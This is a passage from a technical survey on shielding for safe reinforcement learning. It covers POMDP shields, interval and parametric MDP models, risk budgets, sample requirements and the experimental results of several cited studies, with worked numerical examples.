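Junges and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze. Three short passages lead south from a corridor. The middle one ends at the goal and the outer two end in traps. Halfway down, all three passages look alike. The shield lets the robot go south if it is certain to be in the middle passage. If the robot might be in any of the three, the shield blocks south, and the robot has to go north to the corridor, where the junctions look different from one another. It can then find the middle passage and come back down. The same observation can require opposite actions, so the shield has to keep track of what the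 robot has already seen.

A set of possible states can be unsafe even when each state in it would be safe on its own. If a robot is at one of two identical forks, with a trap on the left at one and on the right at the other, it has no safe turn until it learns which fork it is at. Every subset of a safe set is safe, because ruling out a possibility cannot add a danger. A program therefore needs to store only the safe sets that are not contained in larger safe sets.

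The number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, so Junges and colleagues avoid checking them one by one. They start from the goal and use a solver for logical formulas to find a simple policy that succeeds from some further sets. They then treat those sets as additional goals and search again. Stopping the search early gives a smaller region that is still safe, so the shield is correct but more restrictive. In their tests, the full search took between 2 seconds and 13 minutes.

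### Shields, state estimators and training

Carr and colleagues combined these shields with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions. They started from the graph of a POMDP, without transition probabilities or rewards, and tested the combination in six small grid worlds. The numbers of possible sets below come from Junges and colleagues, who designed the tests.

| Environment | Task | States | Possible sets of states | Time to compute shield |
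|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Cross a maze of traps without knowing the exact position | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 s |
| Refuel | Drive a rover past an obstacle without running out of energy | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 s |
| Rocks | Deliver a valuable rock and leave dangerous ones alone | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s |
| Evade | Reach an exit without being caught by a faster robot | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 142 s |
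| Intercept | Meet another robot before it leaves | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 116 s |
| Avoid | Cross the grid while keeping away from patrols | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 s |

The same graph can also be used to build a state estimator, which gives the agent the set of possible states as an extra input and leaves every action available. When Carr and colleagues compared this estimator with a shield, the estimator sped up learning in some environments, especially Obstacle and Avoid. It did not make the agent safe, because it summarizes the past and does not check what an action may lead to. In one Obstacle run, an unshielded agent that tracked its possible positions valued "south" at 784 and "west" at 733. It went south twice and hit a trap.

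In another Obstacle test, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the observation, the set of possible states and the list of actions that a shield would allow. A shielded agent that received only the observation still did far better. The unshielded agent had to learn how to use the list, and while learning it could take actions that were not on the list.

The main experiments used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to high rewards. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation. The table shows the number of violations, averaged over the six environments.

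| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The last two rows concern whether an agent can eventually do without its shield. A designer might want this if the shield is too strict and reaching a bad state is undesirable but not critical. Carr and colleagues trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then switched it off abruptly. The agents broke the rule in almost half of the remaining episodes, because they had relied on the shield and never learned to avoid some unsafe actions. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield was active fell slowly from 1 to 0. The agents occasionally experienced the penalty for an unsafe action while the shield still blocked most of them. Their rewards stayed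 close to those of permanently shielded agents, but they still committed some violations, and the formal guarantee no longer held.

Shielded agents generally learned faster because they survived long enough to find rewards. In Obstacle, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. In Evade, random actions led to the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, but training with the shield improved the results only slightly. The shield blocked many actions that would rarely have caused a collision, because the graph does not include the probability of each outcome. In Refuel, the shield was a handicap when episodes were very short. Unshielded agents often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while shielded agents turned back to recharge and ran out of time. Learning the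 missing probabilities during training can make such a shield less restrictive if the safety rule tolerates some risk.

### Splitting the graph into parts

All six environments are small. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, tried to handle larger ones by dividing the graph, for instance into the four quadrants of a grid. Each part also includes the states just across its border as end points. If a part does not contain the goal, its shield steers the agent towards a border with a part closer to the goal. During a run, each shield checks the possible states in its own part, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

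The method computed a shield for Obstacle on a 16 × 16 grid in about 25 minutes, compared with 105 minutes for a single shield. It also handled a version of Intercept with 49,235 states, for which the single-shield computation did not finish. The largest single shield that finished covered 10,368 states, about a fifth as many. That is a smaller gain in size than the two orders of magnitude Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe, although the method also solved a larger version of Evade whose full model was too big for them to report its size. Agents with divided shields had no violations and succeeded in 95% of runs after training, the same as with a single shield. During training they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% with a single shield.

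The safety proof shows that no action the combined shield allows can lead to a bad state, but not that an allowed action always exists. For example, if the robot might be in either of two quadrants, one shield could allow only "left" and the other only "right", so the combined shield would allow no action. The designer also has to choose the division by hand.

### Where the graph comes from

Experts usually derive the graph from a design, a map or the rules of a process. Carr, Jansen and colleagues note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, an earlier version of their study, that engineers often know much better whether a transition exists than how likely it is.

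A single observation proves that a transition exists, but no amount of data alone can prove that one is absent. Akshay and colleagues show this with a three-state example. In the middle state, the system moves to the goal with probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. Until the data include that move, they look the same as data from a system that stays there forever. Seeing the move with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 samples if ε is 0.001 and 4.6 million if ε is one in a million. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples based only on the size of the model is always enough, and a shield built from the data might miss a transition that leads to an accident.

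An assumed minimum probability repairs this. Suppose every transition that can happen at all has a probability of at least p_min. The chance that n independent samples of an action in the same state all miss a given transition is then at most

(1 − p_min)ⁿ

If every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min = 0.05, the chance of missing a given one in 90 samples is at most 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. Each action can then have at most 20 possible next states, so a model with 1,000 combinations of state and action has at most 20,000 transitions. Taking 283 samples of each combination, about three times as many, is enough for a 99% chance of seeing all of them. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses this kind of reasoning to learn a graph, with an algorithm that samples each combination until it can rule out the transitions it has not seen.

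Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe another rule for when to stop looking for new transitions. They calculate a lower bound on the probability of each next state seen so far. If two next states have lower bounds of 0.60 and 0.37, at most 0.03 is left, which is too little for another transition when p_min is 0.05. If an expert knows only how many outcomes an action has, the rule is even simpler, and the search can stop once that many different outcomes have occurred.

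The minimum also limits the expected time to reach the goal. Akshay and colleagues prove that this time is at most D / p_minᴰ steps if the shortest path to the goal from every state has at most D steps and the policy reaches the goal with probability one from every state. This bound can be very loose. With D = 5 and p_min = 0.05, it is 16 million steps.

A shield built from a graph learned this way is correct with high confidence rather than certainty, and only if the assumed minimum is true. Collecting the samples is dangerous because it requires trying actions that the shield may later block, so the samples have to come from a simulator or existing records.

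Researchers disagree about whether a minimum probability is easier to justify than a complete graph. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) adopts the minimum as the lighter and more realistic assumption. Kueffner and colleagues lean the same way because the minimum is one number for the whole system. They also report the opposite argument, that when probabilities depend on something uncertain, such as an error rate, people may know what can go wrong but not how rare it is. For shields, this argument for the graph is stronger because the transitions that matter most are often rare faults. If a brake fails once in a million uses, p_min can be no higher than one in a million, and a test would need about 4.6 million samples in a single state. An engineer who knows that the brake can fail only has to add one transition to the graph.

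## Interval models as expert-written starting points

An engineer who doesn't know the exact probability that a robot's wheels slip may still be confident that it lies between 1% and 5%. A range like this gives more information than a transition graph, without requiring the data needed for an exact figure. It also lets a shield enforce a limit such as "at most a 5% risk of falling", which the shield could not do with a graph alone.

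A model built from such ranges is an interval MDP. It has a lower and an upper bound on the transition probability for each state, action and next state. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) introduced these models in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents them as an efficiently solvable special case of an older, more general class. An interval MDP represents the set of all ordinary MDPs whose probabilities lie within the bounds. For this set to be non-empty, the lower bounds for each action must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, as Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) require in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*.

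Givan and colleagues proposed using intervals to represent probabilities that nobody knows exactly, or to cover the differences between states that the designer has merged. For example, the corridor model that left out whether the floor was wet can give the chance of a slide as 1% to 20%, instead of the unsafe average of 2.9%.

### Finding the worst case

Researchers describe the worst case for a robust shield as the outcome of a game. The agent picks an action, an adversary picks probabilities within the intervals, and the next state is drawn at random from those probabilities. Unlike the opponent in the water tank safety game, which chose the next state directly, this adversary controls only the probabilities.

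Let w(s) be the lowest risk of a violation that the agent can guarantee from state s, whatever the adversary does. It is 1 in every violating state. In all other states it satisfies the worst-case Bellman equation, which expresses the risk in one state through the risks in the next:

w(s) = min over a of max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · w(s′)

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of all probability distributions that the intervals allow for action a in state s. The set is usually infinite, but the adversary's best choice is easy to compute. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of such models by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), describes the procedure. The adversary first gives every next state its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the riskiest next state and raising each to its upper bound before moving to the next. The best case uses the reverse order.

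Suppose a robot works on a raised platform, and an action can send it to the centre, to the edge or over the side ("bad").

| Next state | Risk from there | Interval | Probability in worst case | Probability in best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Edge | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Centre | 0 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.71, so the adversary has 0.29 of probability left to assign. It adds 0.04 to "bad" and 0.20 to "edge", which brings both to their upper bounds, and the last 0.05 goes to "centre". The worst-case risk is 0.05 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.11. In the best case, all 0.29 goes to "centre", and the risk is 0.01 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.03. If the limit is 0.05, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic shield allows it.

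If the expert can narrow the intervals to [0.01, 0.02] for "bad", [0.1, 0.14] for "edge" and [0.8, 0.9] for "centre", the worst case falls to 0.02 × 1 + 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.048, and the robust shield also allows the action. Narrowing only the "bad" interval would leave the worst case at 0.08, and narrowing only the "edge" interval would leave it at 0.078. With both narrowed, the new interval for "centre" makes no difference, because "centre" has a worst-case probability of 0.84 either way.

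The risks in the second column come from carrying the same calculation one step further. A program therefore starts with a risk of 1 in violating states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly updates the risk of every state. It stops after h rounds if the limit covers h steps, or when the values settle if the limit covers unlimited time. The original convergence proof assumed that later rewards count for less, which is unsuitable for safety because an accident is just as bad on the thousandth step as on the first. Wu and Koutsoukos proved that the iteration also converges without this assumption, and that the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

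Values that start at zero rise towards the true worst case, so a program that stops early underestimates the risk. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) handles this kind of error by computing a lower and an upper value for every state. A shield should use whichever of the two overestimates the risk.

The adversary may choose new probabilities at every step, even if the real ones are fixed but unknown. Suilen and colleagues report that an adversary that must keep to one choice can do just as much harm, provided that the intervals for each state and action are independent. Because the adversary may change its choice, the guarantee still holds if the real probabilities drift within their bounds, for example as a tyre wears down.

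### Turning worst-case risks into a shield

The simplest robust shield allows an action only if its worst-case risk is within a fixed limit. Comparing the best-case risk with the same limit shows where better knowledge would help. Narrowing the intervals cannot make an action acceptable if even its best case exceeds the limit, and it is unnecessary if the worst case is already within the limit. It can change the decision only for the actions in between, like the one on the platform.

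A robust shield with very wide intervals may classify every action as unacceptable. This happened to Brorholt and colleagues, who started without data. Until the first model update, their robust shields mostly fell back on allowing the least risky action and any others almost as safe, while their optimistic shields allowed nearly every action.

A limit on single decisions ignores past risks. To account for them, a designer can fix a set of permitted actions for each state so that the agent's total risk stays within the limit whichever of them it picks. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) computes such sets, making them as large as possible in total while ensuring that they are safe for all probabilities within the intervals. But fixed sets must be safe even if the agent makes the riskiest permitted choice everywhere else, so in the two-room example they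 can allow the disastrous action in only one room. Heck and colleagues prove that there is always a safe shield that cannot allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. There may be several such shields, and none of them allows everything that the others do.

### A risk budget for uncertain probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid fixed sets by extending the risk budget, described earlier for known probabilities, to interval models. As before, an agent with a budget of q left assigns a new budget q′(s′) to every possible next state. The average of the new budgets must now stay within q even under the worst probabilities in the intervals:

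max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q

Each new budget must still be at least β(s′), which is now an upper bound on the worst-case risk w. A function can serve as β only if applying the worst-case update once more does not increase it in any state.

On the platform with the narrower intervals, suppose the agent has a budget of 5%. It must assign at least 100% to "bad", 20% to "edge" and 0% to "centre", which uses 4.8% in the worst case. In theory, it may distribute the remaining 0.2% in any way that meets the conditions. The implementation raises every budget by the same amount, up to 100%, so "edge" receives about 20.2% and "centre" 0.2%.

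With the original intervals, the action needs a risk budget of 11%, so the agent cannot take it with certainty. But the 5% limit applies to the average budget, and that average includes the agent's random choices. If another action carries no risk, the agent can take the risky one with a probability of 5/11, or about 45%, and the safe one otherwise. A shield with a fixed 5% limit per decision would never allow the risky action. In the implementation, the agent picks two actions and the probability of taking each. If no budgets make this choice acceptable, the shield replaces it with a safe choice computed in advance.

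### What the theorems guarantee

Let p be the permitted risk for the whole run. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound if β at the starting state is at most p. Every policy that obeys the shield then has a total risk of at most p under any probabilities within the intervals, and the agent always has an allowed choice. The proof also covers a shield that uses only a finite safety-relevant fragment, if merged states have the same safety labels, available actions and sets of possible probabilities. If the designer is 95% confident that the intervals contain all the true probabilities, the guarantee holds in the real environment with 95% confidence.

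A second theorem concerns permissiveness. If β equals the exact worst-case risk, the shield costs nothing compared with the best policy that is safe for the whole interval model. If β is too high by at most e, the loss in total reward is at most 2Bε, where B is the largest possible size of the total reward and

ε = e / (e + p − β(start))

For example, if e is 0.001 and β at the start is 0.019 below the limit, ε is 5% and the agent loses at most 10% of B. This theorem requires β at the start to be strictly below p, and the shield's observations over time to determine everything the shield leaves out. Pacman's coins meet the second condition because the positions visited so far show which coins are gone.

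The condition fails in one of the paper's test environments, where an agent fills a data buffer. The buffer's level changes at random but does not affect safety, so the shield's model omits it. The best policy might take risks only when the buffer is nearly empty, and stay within the limit because this is rare. Since the model doesn't include how often this happens, the shield cannot confirm that such a policy is safe. The shield remains sound, but the agent may lose more reward than the theorem allows.

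The last theorem compares the shielded agent with the best safe policy in the real environment, so it also has to account for the width of the intervals. It measures the width by η, the largest total variation distance between the true probabilities of an action's outcomes and any others that the intervals allow. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For rewards that do not lose value over time, the width adds the following term to ε:

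ηH / (κ + ηH)

Here H bounds the expected number of steps until the run is either unsafe or certain to stay safe, and κ is the margin by which some policy beats the safety requirement even in the worst case. This version of the theorem assumes a finite environment and intervals that all give the same transition graph. With H = 100, κ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the term is 50%, and the bound permits a loss as large as B itself. With η = 0.0001, the term falls to 9%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a general formula for H, but it grows exponentially with the number of states, so the theorem is of little use for predicting the loss in a given system. It does show that the loss disappears as the intervals shrink and β becomes exact.

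### How many samples the intervals need

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues computed their intervals from simulator samples instead of asking experts for them. They sampled every action in every state and computed Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard method for estimating a probability from counts. They divided a 5% chance of error among all the transitions, so that they could be 95% confident that every interval was correct.

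Such intervals can be wide. For example, if a model has 1,000 transitions and an accident never occurs in the samples of some action, the upper bound on the accident's probability is 65% after 10 samples, 10% after 100, 1% after 1,000 and 0.05% after 20,000. Even the 1% bound may be too weak, because the adversary can use it at every step, which gives a 63% chance of an accident over 100 steps.

The alternative, treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, fails because it can miss rare accidents. An action with a 5% risk of an accident has about a 60% chance of causing none in 10 samples, and the shield would then assign it zero risk.

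The experiments compared both approaches in two versions of three environments. An earlier shield that knew the exact probabilities served as the reference.

| Environment | States in the shield's model | Safety rule | Permitted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 1,040 | Use the fast mode at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% |
| Media streaming, variant | 2,222 | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 50% |
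| Colour bomb grid | 225 | Never step on a bomb | 50% |
| Colour bomb grid, variant | 4,950 | After a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay for one more | 1% |
| Pacman | 4,624 | Never meet the ghost | 5% |
| Pacman, slippery | 4,624 | The same, but 10% of moves go wrong | 50% |

The experiments used 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. With too few samples, the robust method sometimes produced no shield because the worst-case risk at the start exceeded the limit. This happened in slippery Pacman, even with a limit of 50%. When the method also had to learn the transition graph, it needed a minimum number of samples to rule out unseen transitions, based on an assumed minimum transition probability.

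When the robust method did produce a shield, the agents stayed within the limit. With few samples they were much safer than necessary and earned less, but as the samples increased, their rewards approached those of agents whose shields were built from the true probabilities. Agents with shields built from observed frequencies often broke the limit with small and medium samples, yet they earned high rewards in environments such as Pacman, so a designer comparing only rewards would have chosen the unsafe shield.

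The theorems are stronger evidence for safety than these tests. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained each configuration with only three random seeds and evaluated safety on 15 episodes. If an agent broke the 1% rule in 5% of episodes, even 45 episodes would contain no violation about one time in ten. Four of the six limits were also far looser than a safety-critical application would allow. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since even the smallest grid, with 225 states and five actions, needs 22.5 million simulated steps to sample each state-action pair 20,000 times.

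### Learning from a fixed set of records

A simulator that can start from any state is not always available. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) built interval shields from existing records of an older policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from such records. The designer supplies the transition graph and marks the unsafe states and the goal states.

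Galesloot and colleagues started from methods that try to improve on the older policy without doing much worse. One of these copies the older policy wherever the records contain too few examples of an action, which is safe only if the older policy was safe. They therefore removed the actions that the shield blocks from the older policy and divided those actions' probability equally among the allowed ones. They also restricted the improved policy to allowed actions.

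This shield checks each decision separately and ignores past risk. If every state has an action that meets the chosen risk limit, with high probability the true risk of every allowed action is within that limit. The theorem does not cover states where no action meets the limit. In those states, the shield allows the least risky action and any others with nearly as low a risk.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the methods on a set of random MDPs, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes and a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average result and the average of the worst ten runs. Shielding helped most when data was scarce, and with plenty of data the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally. In Pacman, the worst ten shielded runs did better on average than the average unshielded run, whatever the amount of data.

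These are far more repetitions than in the experiments with risk budgets, but they measure safety only indirectly. Unsafe states carried a negative reward, so a policy with a negative total reward must sometimes have reached one, though a policy with a positive total may have reached one too. With small datasets, the shielded policies had slightly negative totals in the random MDPs, where many actions carry some risk of a trap.

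The intervals can hardly explain the large gains from small datasets. Galesloot and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that gives a margin of error from the number of samples. In the model with 1,000 transitions and 95% confidence, the margin is 23 percentage points after 100 samples and 7 after 1,000, while the limit in three of the four benchmarks was 20%. With so little data, the shield must have relied mainly on the graph, the marked states and the rule for states without an acceptable action. They note that other statistical methods could give narrower intervals. For an accident that never occurs in 1,000 samples, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper bound of 1%, about a seventh of the Hoeffding margin.

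### How an expert should choose intervals

An expert who is unsure should widen the intervals because, like extra transitions in the water tank, wider intervals can make a robust shield more restrictive but not less safe. But the shield can become much more restrictive over long runs. If an expert knows only that the risk per step is between 0.01% and 0.1%, the risk over 100 steps is between about 1% and 10%.

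It is therefore worth spending effort on the intervals that affect the result most. On the platform, raising the probability of "bad" by one percentage point at the expense of "centre" adds one point of risk, while the same change for "edge" adds only a fifth of a point. Raising the lower bound on a good outcome can also help. If the expert raised only the lower bound for "centre" from 0.6 to 0.8, the adversary would have less probability to assign to the other outcomes, and the worst-case risk would fall from 0.11 to 0.08.

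Experts can check their bounds by working out what the bounds imply together. In the original example, "bad" and "edge" have a combined probability of at most 0.35, so "centre" must have at least 0.65, although its stated lower bound is 0.6. If an expert finds 0.65 implausibly high or low, one of the other bounds is probably wrong.

A lower bound of zero needs care because it lets the adversary remove the transition altogether. This is harmless if the robot must avoid an accident whose probability ranges from 0 to 0.05. But if the robot has to get through the stuck door and its chance of opening ranges from 0 to 0.5, the adversary can keep the door shut forever. Suilen and colleagues exclude such intervals from their definition, so that every MDP in the set has the same graph.

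An expert who has a good overall estimate and doubts it only slightly can bound the error of the whole distribution instead of each probability. Suppose the expert estimates probabilities of 0.02 for "bad", 0.15 for "edge" and 0.83 for "centre", which gives a risk of 0.05, and is sure that the total variation distance from the truth is at most 0.03. The adversary then moves 0.03 of the probability from "centre" to "bad", so the worst-case risk is 0.08.

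Expert knowledge can replace a lot of data. In the model with 1,000 transitions, it takes about 525 samples without an accident to establish an upper bound of 2% on the accident probability of one action in one state. An expert who can justify the same bound from the design of a machine needs none of these samples. However, the expert's bound has no 95% confidence level, and its reliability depends entirely on the reasons behind it.

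There is little evidence about how well experts choose these bounds. Both Hamel-De le Court and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues took their intervals from samples. One of Brorholt and colleagues' methods starts from intervals fixed in advance and updates them during training, but they left the effect of choosing different starting intervals to future research. *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Bounded Uncertainty Models* (2025) uses prior knowledge in the form of a set of possible models, including interval MDPs, to speed up learning, not to block unsafe actions. None of these studies measures how often intervals written by people contain the true probabilities, or how much less permissive a shield becomes when cautious experts make the intervals wide.

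## Parametric models, where one unknown appears in many states

An interval model treats a robot's chance of slipping in each state as a separate unknown. But if the same wheels run on the same floor everywhere, one friction value may determine all of these chances. Experts often know such a law from how the machine is built, but don't know its constants, which depend on wear, temperature or the weather.

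A parametric MDP can represent this knowledge. Its transition probabilities are formulas in a few shared parameters. For example, a robot might slip with probability p on a level floor and 2p on a slope. Setting p to a number gives an ordinary MDP, as long as every formula yields a valid probability, so here p can be at most 0.5. In *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019) allow fractions of polynomials as formulas, but they note that most models use only simple ones such as p and 1 − p. Their examples of unknown parameters include a component's failure rate and a wireless channel's packet loss.

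### Checking a whole range of values

Suppose a robot is in the middle of a wet ramp. It slips to the edge with probability p and otherwise gets off safely. At the edge, it falls if it slips again, also with probability p, and otherwise returns to the middle. Let m be the risk of a fall from the middle and e the risk from the edge. Then

m = p · e

e = p + (1 − p) · m

Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for m gives

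m = p² / (1 − p + p²)

Model checkers can do this for larger models by state elimination. They remove one state at a time and redirect the transitions that led to it, until only one transition remains, whose label is the formula for the risk.

A region is a set of parameter values, usually a range for each parameter. To verify a region, the model checker uses a solver for polynomial inequalities to check whether any value in the region raises the risk above the limit. If the solver proves that none does, the whole region is safe. On the ramp, with p between 0.1 and 0.2 and a limit of 5%, the risk is highest at p = 0.2, where it is about 4.8%, so the region passes. Testing a few sample values is not enough in general, because the risk may peak between them.

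In an MDP, each policy has its own formula, and the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues therefore also use parameter lifting, which avoids computing formulas for the risk by giving each state its own copy of the parameter. With simple transition probabilities such as p and 1 − p, the worst value of each copy is at one end of its range, so an adversary only chooses between the lowest and highest value in each state. The resulting game is much like the worst-case calculation for intervals. Solving it may overestimate the risk but never underestimates it. If the result is inconclusive, the model checker splits the region and checks each piece separately, and the overestimate approaches zero as the pieces shrink.

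A shield can underestimate the risk if it chooses a policy separately for each piece, because the best policy may differ from piece to piece and the agent doesn't know which piece contains the true value. Suppose the robot has to leave by one of two ramps. One causes a fall with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p is either 0.1 or 0.9. Whichever value is true, one of the ramps has a risk of only 10%. But a robot that doesn't know the value faces a worst case of 90% on either ramp, or 50% if it chooses by tossing a fair coin. The shield therefore has to fix one policy, then check it on every piece.

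### What independent intervals lose

Suppose a robot tips over only if its wheels slip at one step and grip at the next. If p is the probability of slipping, the risk of tipping is p(1 − p). An expert knows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

The risk peaks at 0.25, when p = 0.5. An interval model gives slipping and gripping separate ranges, each from 0.1 to 0.9, so its adversary can choose 0.9 for both. The risk is then 0.81, even though no single value of p makes both events that likely. With a risk limit of 0.3, a shield that keeps the shared parameter allows the action, while an interval shield blocks it.

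Parameter lifting also starts at 0.81, but splitting the range recovers most of the lost precision. The bound for each half of the range is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For the quarters, it is 0.27 for the two outer quarters and 0.35 for the two middle ones. Halving the two middle quarters lowers their bounds to 0.30 or less, so every piece meets the limit. The proof takes 11 checks in total.

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by merging steps that share a parameter. Its example has the same structure, with a third event that depends on a second parameter. The true maximum is 17.5%, but independent intervals give 29.4%, above the 20% limit. Splitting alone needs at least six checks. Merging turns p and 1 − p into one transition with probability p(1 − p), and a single check is then enough. The new method took seconds to analyse some models with up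 to 100 parameters that the standard method could not analyse. The method applies to models without actions, so a shield designer could use it to check a fixed policy but not to find one.

Independent intervals lose no precision if the same parameter value is worst in every state. On the wet ramp, slipping is bad in both states, so the adversary chooses the highest p in both and the interval model gives the same 4.8%. Precision is lost when a high value is dangerous in one state and a low value is dangerous in another.

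The interval result is the right one if the parameter p can change between steps. If the robot slides from ice, where p is 0.9, onto dry concrete, where p is 0.1, its risk of tipping over is 0.81. The parametric shield is less restrictive because it assumes that p stays the same.

Keeping the shared parameter can also require a lot of computation. Heck and colleagues explain that an interval model without actions can be verified in polynomial time, while verifying a parametric one is as hard as proving that a polynomial in many variables has no real root. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) reports that the problem is this hard even for models without loops whose only formulas are x and 1 − x. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, since models without actions can be verified in polynomial time if the number of parameters is fixed. Splitting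 also becomes harder with more parameters, because halving the range of every parameter creates two pieces for one friction value but 32,768 for 15 parameters.

### Pooling observations from different states

A shared parameter also reduces the data a shield needs. If k states have the same unknown probability and each provides n samples, the designer can estimate it from all kn samples. The margin of error then shrinks by a factor of about √k.

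In the earlier model with 1,000 transitions, 100 samples of each action in each state gave a Hoeffding margin of 23 percentage points. If these transitions belong to 500 state-action pairs, each with the outcomes "slip" and "no slip" and all with the same slip probability, pooling gives 50,000 samples and a margin of 0.6 points. Most of the improvement, a factor of about 22, comes from the larger sample. The rest comes from assigning the whole 5% chance of error to one estimate instead of dividing it among 1,000.

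Pooling also lets the agent collect data where mistakes are harmless. A robot can measure how often it slips in the centre of a platform and use the result to judge the risk at the edge. With separate estimates, it would have to try its actions at the edge to learn the risk there. Brorholt and colleagues estimate every combination of state and action separately. In one of their test environments, an ant slips towards a predator with a probability that rises as the ant gets closer. An expert who knew the formula for this probability could estimate its constants from data collected at a safe distance from the predator.

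In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) pool the counts of transitions that have identical formulas, a technique called parameter tying. If the formulas differ, as with p and 2p, the designer cannot simply add the counts but can still fit p to all the data together.

Once pooling has made the estimate precise, treating the intervals as independent raises the computed worst-case risk only slightly. If the pooled estimate of p is 0.5 with a margin of 0.6 percentage points, the interval model gives the tipping robot a worst-case risk of 0.506 × 0.506, or about 0.256, compared with the true maximum of 0.25. A designer can use the parametric form to estimate p, put the resulting interval into every state and compute an ordinary interval shield. This keeps most of the benefit of the parametric model while avoiding most of the computation.

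### When the assumed form is wrong

Pooling is risky because a mistake in the law affects every state at once. Suppose the slip probability is 2% in 490 of the 500 combinations but 30% in the other ten, on an icy patch. The pooled estimate is about 2.6%, with a margin of 0.6 points. As in the corridor model that left out wetness, the average is correct but far too low for the dangerous states. More data would narrow the interval around 2.6%. Separate intervals from 100 samples each would be very wide, but the ones for the ice would very probably contain 30%.

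A designer can compare the states before pooling their data. 100 samples of each icy combination would include about 30 slips, while the pooled estimate predicts two or three. But this check needs samples from the icy patch, and a cautious agent may have few from the most dangerous places.

One compromise is to pool only states the expert has a specific reason to treat alike, such as those with the same floor material. Another is to let each state's probabilities deviate from the law by a few percentage points, so the shield stays sound if the law is only slightly wrong.

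### Policies for unknown parameter values

Schnitzer and colleagues compute a single robust policy, rather than a shield, for environments whose parameters vary, such as a drone's surroundings in different winds. They assume that each environment's parameters come from the same unknown distribution, and they observe the agent's runs in a sample of environments but not the parameters.

The method uses half of the sampled environments to find a policy and the other half to test it. For each test environment, it learns an interval MDP from the observed runs and calculates the policy's worst-case performance. The lowest of these results becomes the performance guarantee. A statistical theorem then gives an upper bound on the probability that the policy will do worse in a new environment. This bound depends on the number of test environments, not on the size of the model.

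In the drone test, which had 15 parameters and used 300 environments for checking, the policy had at least a 71% chance of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle. With 99% confidence, the probability that a new environment would give a lower chance was at most 2.7%. When the policy was tested in 1,000 new environments, 0.3% of them gave a lower chance. The guarantee still allows almost three missions in ten to fail, so it does not make the drone safe.

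The tests also show what can go wrong when a policy search ignores a shared parameter. In one task, an agent has to complete six successful steps in a row along a chain, and a failed step sends it back to the start. One action succeeds with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. The best policy from interval models needed 485 steps on average in the worst sampled environment, and one trained directly on the sampled environments needed 127. Choosing each action by coin toss gives a 50% chance of success whatever p is, so the agent finishes in 126 steps on average. The interval method could not find this solution because it considered only policies without random choices. But in another task, where a vehicle had to cross a grid while keeping in contact with its controller, the interval method achieved a 79% chance of success in the worst sampled environment, compared with 0.02%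 for direct training.

*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also computes only policies. Its method searches for a policy that works for a sample of parameter values, but Schnitzer and colleagues point out that this requires complete knowledge of each sampled environment.

### Shields for hidden changes in dynamics

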